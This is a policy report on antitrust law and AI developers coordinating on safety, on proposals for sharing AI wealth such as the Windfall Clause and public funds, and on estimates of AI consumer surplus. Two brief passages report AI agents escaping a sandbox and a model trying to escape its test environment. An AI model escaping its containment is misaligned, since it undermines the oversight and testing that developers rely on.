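Competitors often do the same thing for separate reasons, without any agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone and internet subscribers inferred that regional phone companies had a pact because they stayed out of each other's territory. The subscribers also quoted a chief executive who had said that moving into a rival's territory might make quick money, "but that doesn't make it right". The Supreme Court threw out the complaint because each company could have stayed in its own territory without an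 agreement.

Public statements have been enough for other cases to proceed. In 2015, passengers sued the four largest American airlines, alleging that executives had used public talk of "capacity discipline" to signal that they would all limit the number of seats. A judge let the case go ahead, and two of the airlines later settled for a combined $60 million without admitting wrongdoing. The AI plaintiffs have stronger evidence than the phone subscribers had, because an executive openly proposed coordination. But the replies to him were short and set no terms, and Hassabis said that the details needed working through, which suggests that he was not concluding an agreement.

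The subscribers would do much better if the court treated the agreement as illegal *per se*, like price fixing, instead of weighing its effects under the rule of reason. To get that treatment, they would have to persuade the judge, with little precedent to rely on, that slower improvement is a limit on output. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, but the case settled, so no court decided the question.

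Under the rule of reason, the subscribers would first have to show that the agreement substantially harmed competition. The developers could answer that it also helped competition, and the subscribers could reply that a less restrictive approach would have helped as much. Mainly because of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the developers may be unable to cite safety in their answer, even though it would seem to belong there.

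The Society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a potential client until the client had chosen one of them, which stopped clients from comparing prices. The Society argued that bidding wars would push engineers into cheap, careless work, and that people would die when structures failed. This is very similar to the argument that a race between AI developers leads to dangerous models.

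The trial judge rejected the defence without deciding whether bidding was dangerous, and the Supreme Court agreed that he didn't have to. Congress had decided in favour of competition, so a defendant could not justify a restraint by claiming that competition was harmful. The Court added that exceptions for "potentially dangerous goods and services would be tantamount to a repeal" of the Sherman Act, and that anyone who wanted an exception for engineering could ask Congress for one. The Court relied on the same reasoning in 2021, when it held that the social value of college sports did not entitle them to special treatment.

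In the invented figures given earlier, delaying AI releases costs users $15 billion a year and spares the public $30 billion in expected harm. A court following the 1978 decision would count the loss to users but disregard most of the larger gain to the public. That approach is a reasonable way to protect engineers' clients from engineers who want to avoid competitive bidding. Although the Court knew that collapsing buildings also kill passers-by, the approach works less well when the people at risk are not customers.

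Developers have a better defence if they can show that an agreement helps customers choose. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court considered limits on how dentists advertised their prices and quality. Patients find it hard to judge a dentist's work, so the Court thought limits on misleading claims might help competition, and it sent the case back for a closer look. The dentists eventually won. Askell and colleagues make the same point about AI models. A common test with published results would fit this defence well, since buyers could compare models by their scores. A limit on how fast models improve is harder to defend this way because it gives buyers no information.

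Coordinating on safety standards can still be unlawful. In the late 1980s the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a maker of steel electrical conduit. The company and its allies had recruited more than 200 people to join a fire-safety association and vote to keep plastic conduit out of its code. The association was considering a genuine safety question, but the recruits who decided the vote had joined to protect steel conduit from competition.

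Harm may be the hardest part of the case for the subscribers to prove, since they sued six days after the alleged agreement. To win damages, they need to show that they have already lost money, which means estimating how good the chatbots would have been without the agreement. Progress in AI also depends on chips, funding and luck, so a slow year is weak evidence that the agreement was to blame. An injunction is easier to get in this respect, because a threatened loss is enough.

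### Why other critics object

The subscribers agree with David Sacks, the former Trump official who dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own. The usual reply is that a company doing so would lose customers to its rivals, but this argument is stronger for long delays than for short ones. Developers do sometimes pause voluntarily. Fortune reported in late September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its AI agents had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated testing environment. But a pause of a few weeks to fix a specific fault is very different from a year of slower progress, and Sacks's challenge gives a company no way to survive a year of slower progress.

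Others worry about the companies trying to catch up. Critics told NPR that a slowdown among the largest developers could consolidate their power (Allyn, 2026, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*). This would hurt users later by leaving them fewer companies to choose from.

Whether a coordinated slowdown entrenches the leading developers depends on whom it binds. Suppose a small developer is four months behind. If the leaders halve their pace and it does not, it catches up in eight months, and users gain a new competitor. If a law halves everybody's pace, the small developer needs eight months instead of four just to reach the leaders' present position. Fixed costs add to its disadvantage. A $20 million audit takes 0.1% of revenue at a company with sales of $20 billion, but 20% at one with sales of $100 million. A private pact among four leaders might therefore entrench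 them less than a law that doesn't exempt small developers.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had made a similar accusation against Amodei more than a year before the pacing essay. In June 2025 he told reporters in Paris that Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever claimed this. Huang has a financial interest, because Nvidia sells developers the chips they train models on and would probably sell fewer if they slowed down.

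Doctorow thinks that AI developers want to stop competing because the race is ruining them, but that they face two obstacles. A pact between them would be illegal, and customers could switch to Chinese open-weight models, which they can download and run themselves and which he puts only four months behind the American leaders. He argues that warnings about superintelligence would remove both obstacles by persuading the government to permit the pact and ban the Chinese models. As evidence that technology companies collude when they can, he cites secret agreements not to recruit each other's engineers. Those agreements did exist, and the Justice Department sued six companies over them in 2010.

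His account of the incentives is plausible, but much of his conclusion depends on treating the danger from AI as hype. Developers could profit from a slowdown that also prevents a disaster. He does identify a sign of a cartel that users can watch for, which is developers pushing hard for limits on open models. A pact raises developers' profits only if customers have nowhere else to go. The sign is imperfect because developers worried about safety might push for the same limits.

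President Trump was suspicious for the opposite reason, asking why the industry's leaders wanted regulation that would, if strongly enforced, "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He and Doctorow can't both be right about the same rules, because a law that bankrupts developers doesn't help them by providing cover for a cartel.

Karpf objects to letting the industry supervise itself under proposals that all happen to benefit Anthropic, though he believes that Amodei is sincere and does not defend the race. Amodei had compared his outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so an evaluator earning a fifth of that at the next desk would sooner or later apply for one.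 He compared the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

If Karpf is right, users could wait longer for models that are no safer. Amodei's November principles partly address this concern because they would legally require outside evaluators, but they do not specify who would pay those evaluators.

### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei wanted the government to mediate between developers "or at least enable" their discussions, by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The argument for a waiver is that fear of being sued can prevent legal conversations. Two developers might want to discuss a model that had tried to escape its test environment. Users would lose nothing from that discussion and might well benefit. But a company lawyer who has read the *Buist* complaint could reasonably advise against the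 meeting, given the risk of treble damages and the cost of years in court.

Congress has made similar allowances before. Under a 1984 law, companies that notify the government of a joint research venture face only single damages if a court later finds it unlawful. The Defense Production Act allows the government to approve voluntary agreements between competitors and protect them from antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

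Amodei says he ultimately needs an agreement on speed, which a waiver for conversations would not obviously cover. This is the main difficulty with calling the waiver narrow. A waiver limited to exchanging test results is easy to defend, because developers can do that with almost no harm to users. One wide enough to permit an agreement on speed would also permit the loss the subscribers describe, and somebody outside the industry would have to judge whether the added safety was worth it.

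Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, but they propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership.

Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November took a similar position, opposing a formal exemption but welcoming guidance from regulators. A good model is the 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies sharing technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to have antitrust problems. Regulators could issue a similar statement about AI, listing the kinds of test results and incident reports that developers may exchange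 and warning them not to discuss prices or release dates. Developers with a more unusual plan can already describe it to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would sue.

Unlike an exemption, guidance would not protect developers from private lawsuits. It only describes what the government intends to do, so customers could still bring a case like *Buist* over an arrangement that regulators had approved.

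## The view that developers keep the gains unless rules make them share

Safety testing an AI model doesn't compensate an accountant who loses her job to it. Even if the model is perfectly safe, the money it saves will go to her employer, the developer and their shareholders. People who worry about this often support coordination on safety, but they think it can reduce the harm AI does without changing who receives the wealth. They want rules for sharing that wealth in place before any developer is rich enough to resist them.

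In the earlier invented example of a testing agreement, the public gained $30 billion a year in avoided harm, which is a real benefit but not money people can spend. If an agreement also weakens competition, as the *Buist* plaintiffs argue, developers may keep more of AI's value than before, so anyone who accepts that argument also has a reason to want rules that make them share it.

### How the Windfall Clause would work

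In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed that developers sign a contract now to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous. Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI published the proposal, and OpenAI was among the funders. They feared that AI could replace most human labour while a handful of companies dominated the industry. Antitrust law might not prevent that dominance, because an American company may lawfully become a monopoly by having the best product.

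The clause measures a company's yearly profit before income tax against gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A fixed sum in dollars would become less and less remarkable as the economy grew. O'Keefe and colleagues treat a profit of at least 1% of world output as a windfall, and found no company in history that had earned one. Their example schedule has four brackets:

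| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Share of that slice the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. A company with profits of 2% of world output would owe nothing on the first 0.1%, 1% of the next 0.9% and 20% of the last 1%:

(0 × 0.1) + (0.01 × 0.9) + (0.20 × 1) = 0.209

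A company whose profit equals 2% of world output would therefore owe 0.209% of world output, or about 10.5% of its profit. If world output were $120 trillion, the company would earn $2.4 trillion and give away about $251 billion. The share of profit owed rises gradually, from 0.9% for a company earning 1% of world output to 18.1% for one earning 10%. A company never gains by earning less, since it keeps at least half of every extra dollar.

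The 1% bracket is mainly meant to get companies used to paying. It roughly matches what large American companies already give to charity, and a company that has made small payments for years will find it harder to claim later that it never meant to be bound. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, only Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach this bracket. Apple has since reached it, with pre-tax profit of about $123 billion in 2024, on which it would have owed a little over $100 million.

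A developer earning $100 billion a year would owe nothing under the clause. The clause is insurance against an extreme outcome that O'Keefe and colleagues consider unlikely, and they expect other policies to deal with milder ones. It would not compensate users for an ordinary slowdown, or the accountant if AI took her job without making any company rich enough to owe anything.

### Why a company might sign early

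A company can cheaply promise to give away money it will probably never earn. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a developer with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, when world output might be $268 trillion. It would then owe $488 billion a year. Because investors care less about distant payments, the calculation discounts them by 10% for each year of waiting, which makes the whole stream worth $65 billion today. With a 1% chance of having to pay, the expected cost is about $650 million. (This multiplies by 0.9 for each year. The more usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.1 billion.) Either figure covers the entire commitment, whereas the largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave away $447 million in that year alone.

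The company would benefit as soon as it signed. It might recruit more easily, since many AI researchers prefer to work for responsible employers. O'Keefe and colleagues cite one study which found that companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages. Governments might also be less inclined to impose special taxes or seize the company's assets. In 1946, fear of seizure prompted a mining company in the Belgian Congo to offer the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The company had made a fortune from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb, and the governor declined the cheque to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits.

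The promise becomes more expensive as a windfall becomes more likely. If the developer's chance of one were 20% instead of 1%, the expected cost would rise from $650 million to $13 billion, and an earlier windfall would raise it further. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore called the project time-sensitive. They also concede that, because directors have a duty to their shareholders, the companies most willing to sign should be those that least expect a windfall.

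### Who would distribute the money and enforce the promise

The developer would make its contract with a distributor, an outside body that receives the money and passes it on. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three possibilities:

- **A global wellbeing fund.** Experts from several countries award grants to the projects that do the most good per dollar.
- **A trust for everyone.** All living people, or all adults, are equal beneficiaries.
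- **An "AI for Good" fund.** An oversight body pays specialist teams to apply AI to problems such as disease and poor infrastructure.

The trust is the easiest to explain, but it would give each person little. In the 2060 example, $488 billion divided among 10 billion people is $49 each per year. The charity evaluator GiveWell has found that some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, do more good per dollar than cash, which favours the expert fund. But people might reasonably object to a small committee deciding how to spend half a trillion dollars a year on their behalf. O'Keefe and colleagues leave the choice open and suggest safeguards such as elections for some of the decision-makers and a watchdog with a contractual right to sue them.

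If the developer refused to pay, the distributor could sue it. Shareholders might also sue, to stop the company from giving their money away. O'Keefe and colleagues think the shareholders would lose in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, because courts there judge a business decision by what directors could expect when they made it. For example, Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg stock options in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million, and he later made more than $5 billion from them. The grant looks extravagant in hindsight but was reasonable at the time, and the same would be true of a windfall promise. Shareholders would also normally have only three years from the signing to sue.

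Courts might not be able to control a developer that earned more than 1% of world output. It could hire the best lawyers, pressure politicians, or use AI systems that nobody else has. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing countries with strong courts. They also suggest giving the body that distributes the money shares in the developer and access to any AI that would help the developer in a lawsuit. They concede that none of this would guarantee payment if the rule of law broke down.

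### Shifting or spending the profits

A developer could try to avoid a windfall payment by moving its profits to a subsidiary that never signed the contract. The contract can prevent this by counting the profits of the whole corporate group, wherever it earns them. The developer also could not quickly pay everything out to shareholders, because a binding windfall payment is a debt, and a company may only pay dividends from what is left after its debts.

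Selling the technology to a company outside the clause would not help shareholders either. Suppose the technology is worth $3 trillion and, to keep the arithmetic simple, the clause would take two thirds of that, a higher rate than in the schedule. Shareholders would keep $1 trillion. If an outside buyer offered $2 trillion, the price would count as profit and the clause would take two thirds of it, leaving shareholders with about $670 billion. They should therefore refuse any offer below $3 trillion.

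Spending the money is a better way to avoid sharing it. A developer that takes in $3 trillion and spends $2.9 trillion on research, salaries and computing has a profit of $100 billion and owes nothing. The spending may be sensible, or it may mainly enrich employees and extend the company's lead. O'Keefe and colleagues chose a schedule without sudden jumps in the total owed, so that there is no obvious point at which a company would start hiding profit. They leave the accounting rules for reinvestment to later work. They also mention the alternative of using the company's stock market value, which is harder to push down without angering shareholders, but a company might then have to pay in a year when it made no profit.

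Investors might also prefer developers that have not signed, which would put the more public-spirited companies at a disadvantage. O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern. They tentatively suggest paying the distributor in shares and giving new investors a prior claim on the profits.

### Control of the donated money as a prize

A writer using the name Larks argued in March 2023, in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, that the windfall clause could intensify the race between developers, despite the hope that it would calm the race by letting the winner keep less. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a company and the clause takes half of its profits. The founder's own share falls from 10% to 5% of the total, but if management chooses the good causes, the founder also directs the other 50%. The founder can't spend that money on personal luxuries but can use it to fund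 political causes, which very rich people often care about more. A rival who detests those causes then has an extra reason to win.

A commenter pointed out that the three distributors O'Keefe and colleagues sketched would be independent of the developer. Larks replied that the criticism was of how companies would probably apply the idea, and knew of no company that had set up a legally binding trust for the purpose. Management would also have a lot of influence over who ran one. Larks proposes that all developers name the same beneficiaries in advance, perhaps every person in the world equally. The founder would then gain no influence by winning, and rivals would have less to fear from losing. This seems right, and it is another reason for developers to adopt a common clause instead of separate ones.

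Larks also noticed a smaller flaw: the clause counts profit before tax, and American companies can generally deduct donations only up to 10% of their taxable income. If the clause took 50% of each extra dollar and a future government taxed it at 60%, the company would owe $1.10 on that dollar. Counting profit after tax would solve this. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a well-designed tax could replace the payment.

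### Sharing ownership and access beforehand

Critics also object that the clause does nothing until one company is already extraordinarily powerful. Saffron Huang and Sam Manning make this argument in *Predistribution over Redistribution*, published by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. They favour changing who owns things and who can use them, so that the economy produces a less unequal result to begin with (predistribution), over moving money afterwards (redistribution).

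Huang and Manning doubt that a company on that scale would keep its promise, or that governments would let one exist. The Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, had revenue of about 0.4% of world output at its peak in the 1970s, and the government broke it up. A windfall of 1% of world output would be more than twice as large, and all of it would be profit. If Huang and Manning are right that governments would step in first, the clause may never matter. But O'Keefe and colleagues see the threat of government action as a reason to sign, since a company that expects heavy taxes or expropriation anyway loses less by promising to share.

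Huang and Manning also calculate that a company earning 10% of world output would give away only about 1.81% of its profits. The correct figure is 18.1%, because under the schedule the company owes 1.81% of *world output*. With world output at $120 trillion, it would give away about $2.2 trillion of its $12 trillion in profits. Huang and Manning's main objection, about power, does not depend on this number.

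CIP lists six kinds of policy as a starting point:

1. Give more people a financial stake in AI companies, for example by encouraging the companies to list on the stock market.
2. Reward AI development that helps people get ahead, in areas such as education, health and farming.
3. Share computing power, support open-source models and train people around the world.
4. Make advanced models work in more languages, with simple interfaces, before release.
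5. Build public digital infrastructure, since more than a billion people have no internet access.
6. Support tools that extend what workers can do instead of replacing them.

These policies would start to help now, without anyone having to trust a future giant. They would also cost money now, and Huang and Manning accept that some could slow growth for a while. The first policy would work best in the scenario that worries O'Keefe and colleagues, in which AI can do every job better and more cheaply. Training would not get the accountant back to work, but shares in AI companies would still pay her. The third could conflict with coordination on safety. Developers that agree to withhold a dangerous model cannot also release it as open source, and outsiders could use shared computing power to train models that no agreement covers.

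### Taxes, basic income and capital accounts

A government can tax profits whether or not companies agree to share them. On the $2.4 trillion profit in the earlier example, the 21% federal corporate tax would raise about $500 billion before deductions, twice as much as the Windfall Clause. But the US government would mostly spend it on Americans. O'Keefe and colleagues preferred the clause partly because its money could go to any country and partly because they thought a global tax was politically infeasible.

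In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei fears that the economy could become stuck in "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality". He first suggests measures to slow job losses, including wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job, and tax incentives for employers who keep their staff. If demand for labour fell permanently, he would turn to long-term income support, such as a universal basic income paid for by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. He gives no rates or amounts.

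How much of the gains a government can collect depends on which tax it uses. A tax on company profits raises nothing from a developer that spends all its revenue on growth, and neither would the Windfall Clause. A capital gains tax applies to shareholders who got rich as the share price rose, but usually only when they sell. A founder with $100 billion in shares can borrow against them instead and pay no capital gains tax for decades.

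Amodei also mentions universal capital accounts. A government or donor puts money into an investment account for each person, who then owns a small part of the economy. If $1,000 of shares rose tenfold, the holder would have $10,000 without any new tax. The account has to be set up before shares rise, which makes it a form of predistribution, whereas a basic income can start at any time. The US government already runs a small version that puts $1,000 into an account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, but this leaves out nearly everybody whose job is at risk today.

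### Public wealth funds

Governments could also own part of the developers. In June 2026, President Trump told reporters that he might make the public partners in AI companies, which he said "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). OpenAI would donate shares to a proposed Public Wealth Fund, but Anthropic was not taking part (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*). The plan had no legal mechanism at the time (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*).

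A month later, Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, gave the size of the possible gift as 5% of OpenAI. At Stan's valuation of $850 billion, that stake would be worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 for each American. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a 50% public stake in the major AI companies, which he expects to create a fund of $7 trillion, or about $20,000 per person. If the fund paid out 4% a year, each American would get about $800 annually, which would be welcome but far less than a salary.

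Sanders compares his plan to the funds of Norway and Alaska. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that Silicon Valley companies are very different from the industries behind those funds. One important difference is that Norway's oil belonged to the state before anyone drilled for it, whereas OpenAI's shares already have owners. O'Keefe and colleagues noted that if the US government took shares by force, the courts might make it pay for them. If taxpayers had to spend $7 trillion on a $7 trillion fund, they would gain only if the shares later rose in value.

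Developers may have their own reasons to offer the government shares. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. Owning shares would give the government a financial reason to let the AI race continue. If a mandatory slowdown cut share prices by 10%, a $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion on paper.

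Nearly seven in ten Americans support a compulsory transfer from AI companies, according to *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (Diamant, 2026). The British MP Liam Byrne called for a National AI Dividend Fund in August. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) presents the fund as a way to help build AI infrastructure while sharing the wealth.

### The OpenAI Foundation's stake

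OpenAI already has a charity as a major shareholder. Until October 2025 it also capped investors' returns, which for its first investors meant at most 100 times their money. If one of these investors had put in $10 million and the stake had grown to $5 billion, the investor would have kept $1 billion and the non-profit that controlled OpenAI would have received the rest. O'Keefe and colleagues cited this cap as a precedent for their proposed windfall clause.

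OpenAI then replaced the cap with ordinary shares, so the same investor would now keep all $5 billion. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the company when the change took effect, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant entitling it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. It appoints the company's board and can replace directors at any time.

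Whether the public gained from the exchange depends on how well OpenAI does. The Foundation benefits from any growth, while under the cap it would have received the largest sums only after investors had made enormous returns. If OpenAI achieves the extreme success that the Windfall Clause is meant for, the old structure could have given the public much more. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that a deal at fair market value would have left the non-profit with more than half of the shares, and OpenAI's answer was the warrant.

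The OpenAI Foundation held assets worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and gave away about $41 million that year, or 25 cents for every $1,000 of assets, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The comparison is a little unfair, because the restructuring was only two months old and the Foundation had begun the year with about $14 million. It has since hired more staff, and McKay reported in *OpenAI Completes Restructuring* that it had earmarked $25 billion for medical research and protection against AI's risks. The Foundation is not legally a private foundation, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), so it does not have to follow the American rule that private foundations pay out about 5% of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion.

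To spend its wealth, the Foundation needs dividends or buyers for its shares. A stock market listing would make selling easier, and OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for one in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Until the Foundation sells, its ability to help the public depends on OpenAI's share price. It also oversees OpenAI's safety practices, so it faces the same conflict as a government with a large stake. Delaying a model could reduce the money the Foundation has for medical research.

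### Sharing between countries

Most people live in countries without a leading AI developer, and a national tax or wealth fund elsewhere would probably give them nothing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes three things that richer countries and companies could share with these countries: the resources for building AI, such as computing power and data; access to finished models; and money from profits or taxes. Money is the most flexible, but resources do more for a country that wants a say in how AI develops, because a country that only rents foreign models still depends on their owners.

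Some of the gains may spread without any policy, since people in most countries can already use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. But a chatbot is little use to someone without reliable internet. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with digital infrastructure and AI tools for development goals, which carry little risk. They are more cautious about sharing the most capable systems, which could spread dangerous abilities.

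Dennis and colleagues also see sharing as a way to make coordination work. Countries with leading developers could offer other countries access to AI's benefits in return for following safety rules, which would give those countries a reason to stay in an agreement. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, similarly proposes redistributing economic gains and transferring technology while preventing dangerous capabilities from spreading. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the bargain could turn into coercion if a powerful country used it to extract unrelated concessions.

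### Who pays, who receives and when

| Route | Who pays | Who receives | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Shareholders of companies that sign | People or projects anywhere, through a distributor | Mostly after profits pass 1% of world output |
| Taxes and basic income | Companies or their investors | Residents of the taxing country | Once there are profits or gains to tax |
| Capital accounts | Taxpayers or donors | Each account holder | When holders may withdraw |
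| Public wealth fund | Existing shareholders, or taxpayers if the state buys the shares | Citizens | When the fund pays out |
| Foundation stake | Other shareholders, who own less of the company | Whoever the foundation supports | When it receives dividends or sells shares |
| International sharing | Richer countries and developers | Poorer countries | Now for access and infrastructure, later for profits |

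Very little of this is binding. The OpenAI Foundation legally owns its shares and warrant, but it has wide discretion over when to spend the money and on what. Existing corporate taxes and the American children's accounts are law, though Congress did not design either to share AI's gains. Amodei's ideas are recommendations to governments. Trump's partnership and OpenAI's 5% stake have only been discussed, Byrne's fund is a proposal, and Sanders's plan is a bill that would need to pass Congress. Developers can therefore coordinate on safety today without any new obligation to share what they earn.

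Coordination could benefit everyone, harm users or mainly enrich developers, depending on several facts. Sharing rules matter more if developers capture most of AI's value. If users already capture most of it through low prices, a slowdown hurts them more and leaves less profit to share. The public's gain depends on whether one company's safety work also protects its rivals' customers and outsiders, and on whether the added safety is worth the wait for better models. None of these gains will last if companies can profit by breaking their promises. Similar agreements on safety and quality in other industries show who gained in practice.

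## Who captures the value of AI now

Companies usually keep very little of the value of what they invent. William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations. Nearly all the rest went to consumers through lower prices. If AI follows the same pattern, users have far more at stake than developers do.

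Nordhaus studied American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. A company that finds a cheaper way to make something can leave its price alone and keep the saving as profit, unless competition forces the price down. If companies had usually kept the saving, profits would have risen along with productivity. Productivity grew a great deal, but profits above a normal return on capital stayed tiny. Nordhaus concluded that innovators kept about 7% of the benefit at first, and judged that they then lost about a fifth of this extra profit each year as rivals caught up.

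If an invention is worth $100 a year to society, then on these figures the inventor earns $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and $4.48 in the third. After 20 years the inventor has earned about $35 out of $2,000, or 1.7%, which is close to Nordhaus's result.

The estimate is an average over a whole economy, and some companies did far better. AI developers could too. Few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, which weakens the competition that pushes prices down. A developer whose AI could do most office work might stop selling it to accountancy firms and open one of its own, keeping gains that customers would otherwise have received. And if AI speeds up the development of its own successors, a leader's advantage might grow each year instead of shrinking by a fifth.

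### What AI is worth to its users

In an early estimate, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson put Americans' consumer surplus from generative AI at $97 billion in 2024 (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI*, 2025). OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google together earned about $7 billion from generative AI in the United States that year.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and three colleagues have since repeated the exercise in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026). In March 2026, they asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for one month in exchange for money. Each person received one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the share of people who accepted each amount, they estimated that users would need $124.50 a month on average. Multiplied by 115 million users and 12 months,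 that makes a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Anyone who gives up a $20 subscription also saves $20, so the answers should already be net of the price.

The average hides a huge spread. The median user wanted only about $11 a month, while 12% refused even $500. At $500 each, that 12% contributes about $60 of the $124.50. If everybody valued AI as the median user does, the total would be about $16 billion a year. (For 2025 the paper gives the median as $3.39 in one place and $2.27 in another.)

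The offers were hypothetical, so nobody lost money by answering carelessly. People also tend to demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the amount people demand is the right measure for those who already use AI, but that doesn't mean these users would pay $124.50 a month for a chatbot. The respondents all take online surveys and may be keener on technology than most people.

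Other weaknesses could make the total too low. The calculation caps the value anyone places on AI at $500 a month. Respondents may have forgotten the AI inside search engines and customer service, and a year without AI could be more than twelve times as bad as a month without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues expect most of the biases to be similar in every survey, which would make the growth in the total more reliable than the total itself.

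By July 2026 the surplus had reached $183 billion, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, the same research team's running estimate. All the growth since March came from new users, because the average value per user fell slightly. This may be because newcomers use chatbots less than early users do. Still, the fall is a reason not to assume that users gain whenever models improve.

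### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from what it tells investors and from documents that journalists have seen. The table gives both companies' results for July to September 2026, from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) and *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

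| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | about 47% | almost 50% |
| Adjusted operating result | about $2.5 billion profit | $10.9 billion loss |
| The same, as a share of revenue | 15% | −109% |

Anthropic's "adjusted" results leave out share-based pay and, in this quarter, $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations to charity. With those costs included, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. On the adjusted measure, the two companies together lost more than $8 billion in three months, although each company decides which costs to leave out.

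Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, one of the largest any company has recorded, although its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, explains that $72.4 billion of the loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lenders can exchange for shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the shares it had promised to the lenders, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss, even though it is unrelated to what customers paid. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable.

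OpenAI lost money in 2025, but the size of the loss depends on the measure. *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (TechSpot, 2026) gives a loss of $21 billion, which is consistent with revenue of $13 billion and spending of $34 billion. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) gives a net loss of about $38.5 billion from the audited accounts, which also includes items outside day-to-day business.

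According to Long Yue (2026), in the Chinese-language *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长*, OpenAI's accounts for January to March 2026 show revenue of $5.7 billion and spending of $3.5 billion on serving customers, mostly on the computing that produces answers. That left $2.2 billion, or 39% of revenue, but research and development cost $8.6 billion. So OpenAI charges its customers more than it costs to serve them, but far less than it needs to pay for its next models.

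Investors cover the difference, so they are paying for part of the users' surplus. They will not do so forever, and prices could rise when they stop, even without any agreement between developers. A court would have to separate this cause from the effect of an agreement before it could award the *Buist* subscribers anything.

### Why the figures should not be added together

Consumer surplus, revenue, profit and market value are all measured in dollars, but they are different quantities. The user from earlier would pay up to $50 a month for a chatbot and pays $20. If serving that user costs the developer $15 a month, the user gains $30 and the developer gains $5, for a total of $35. Adding the $20 of revenue to the $30 of surplus would give $50, which counts the $15 cost as a gain.

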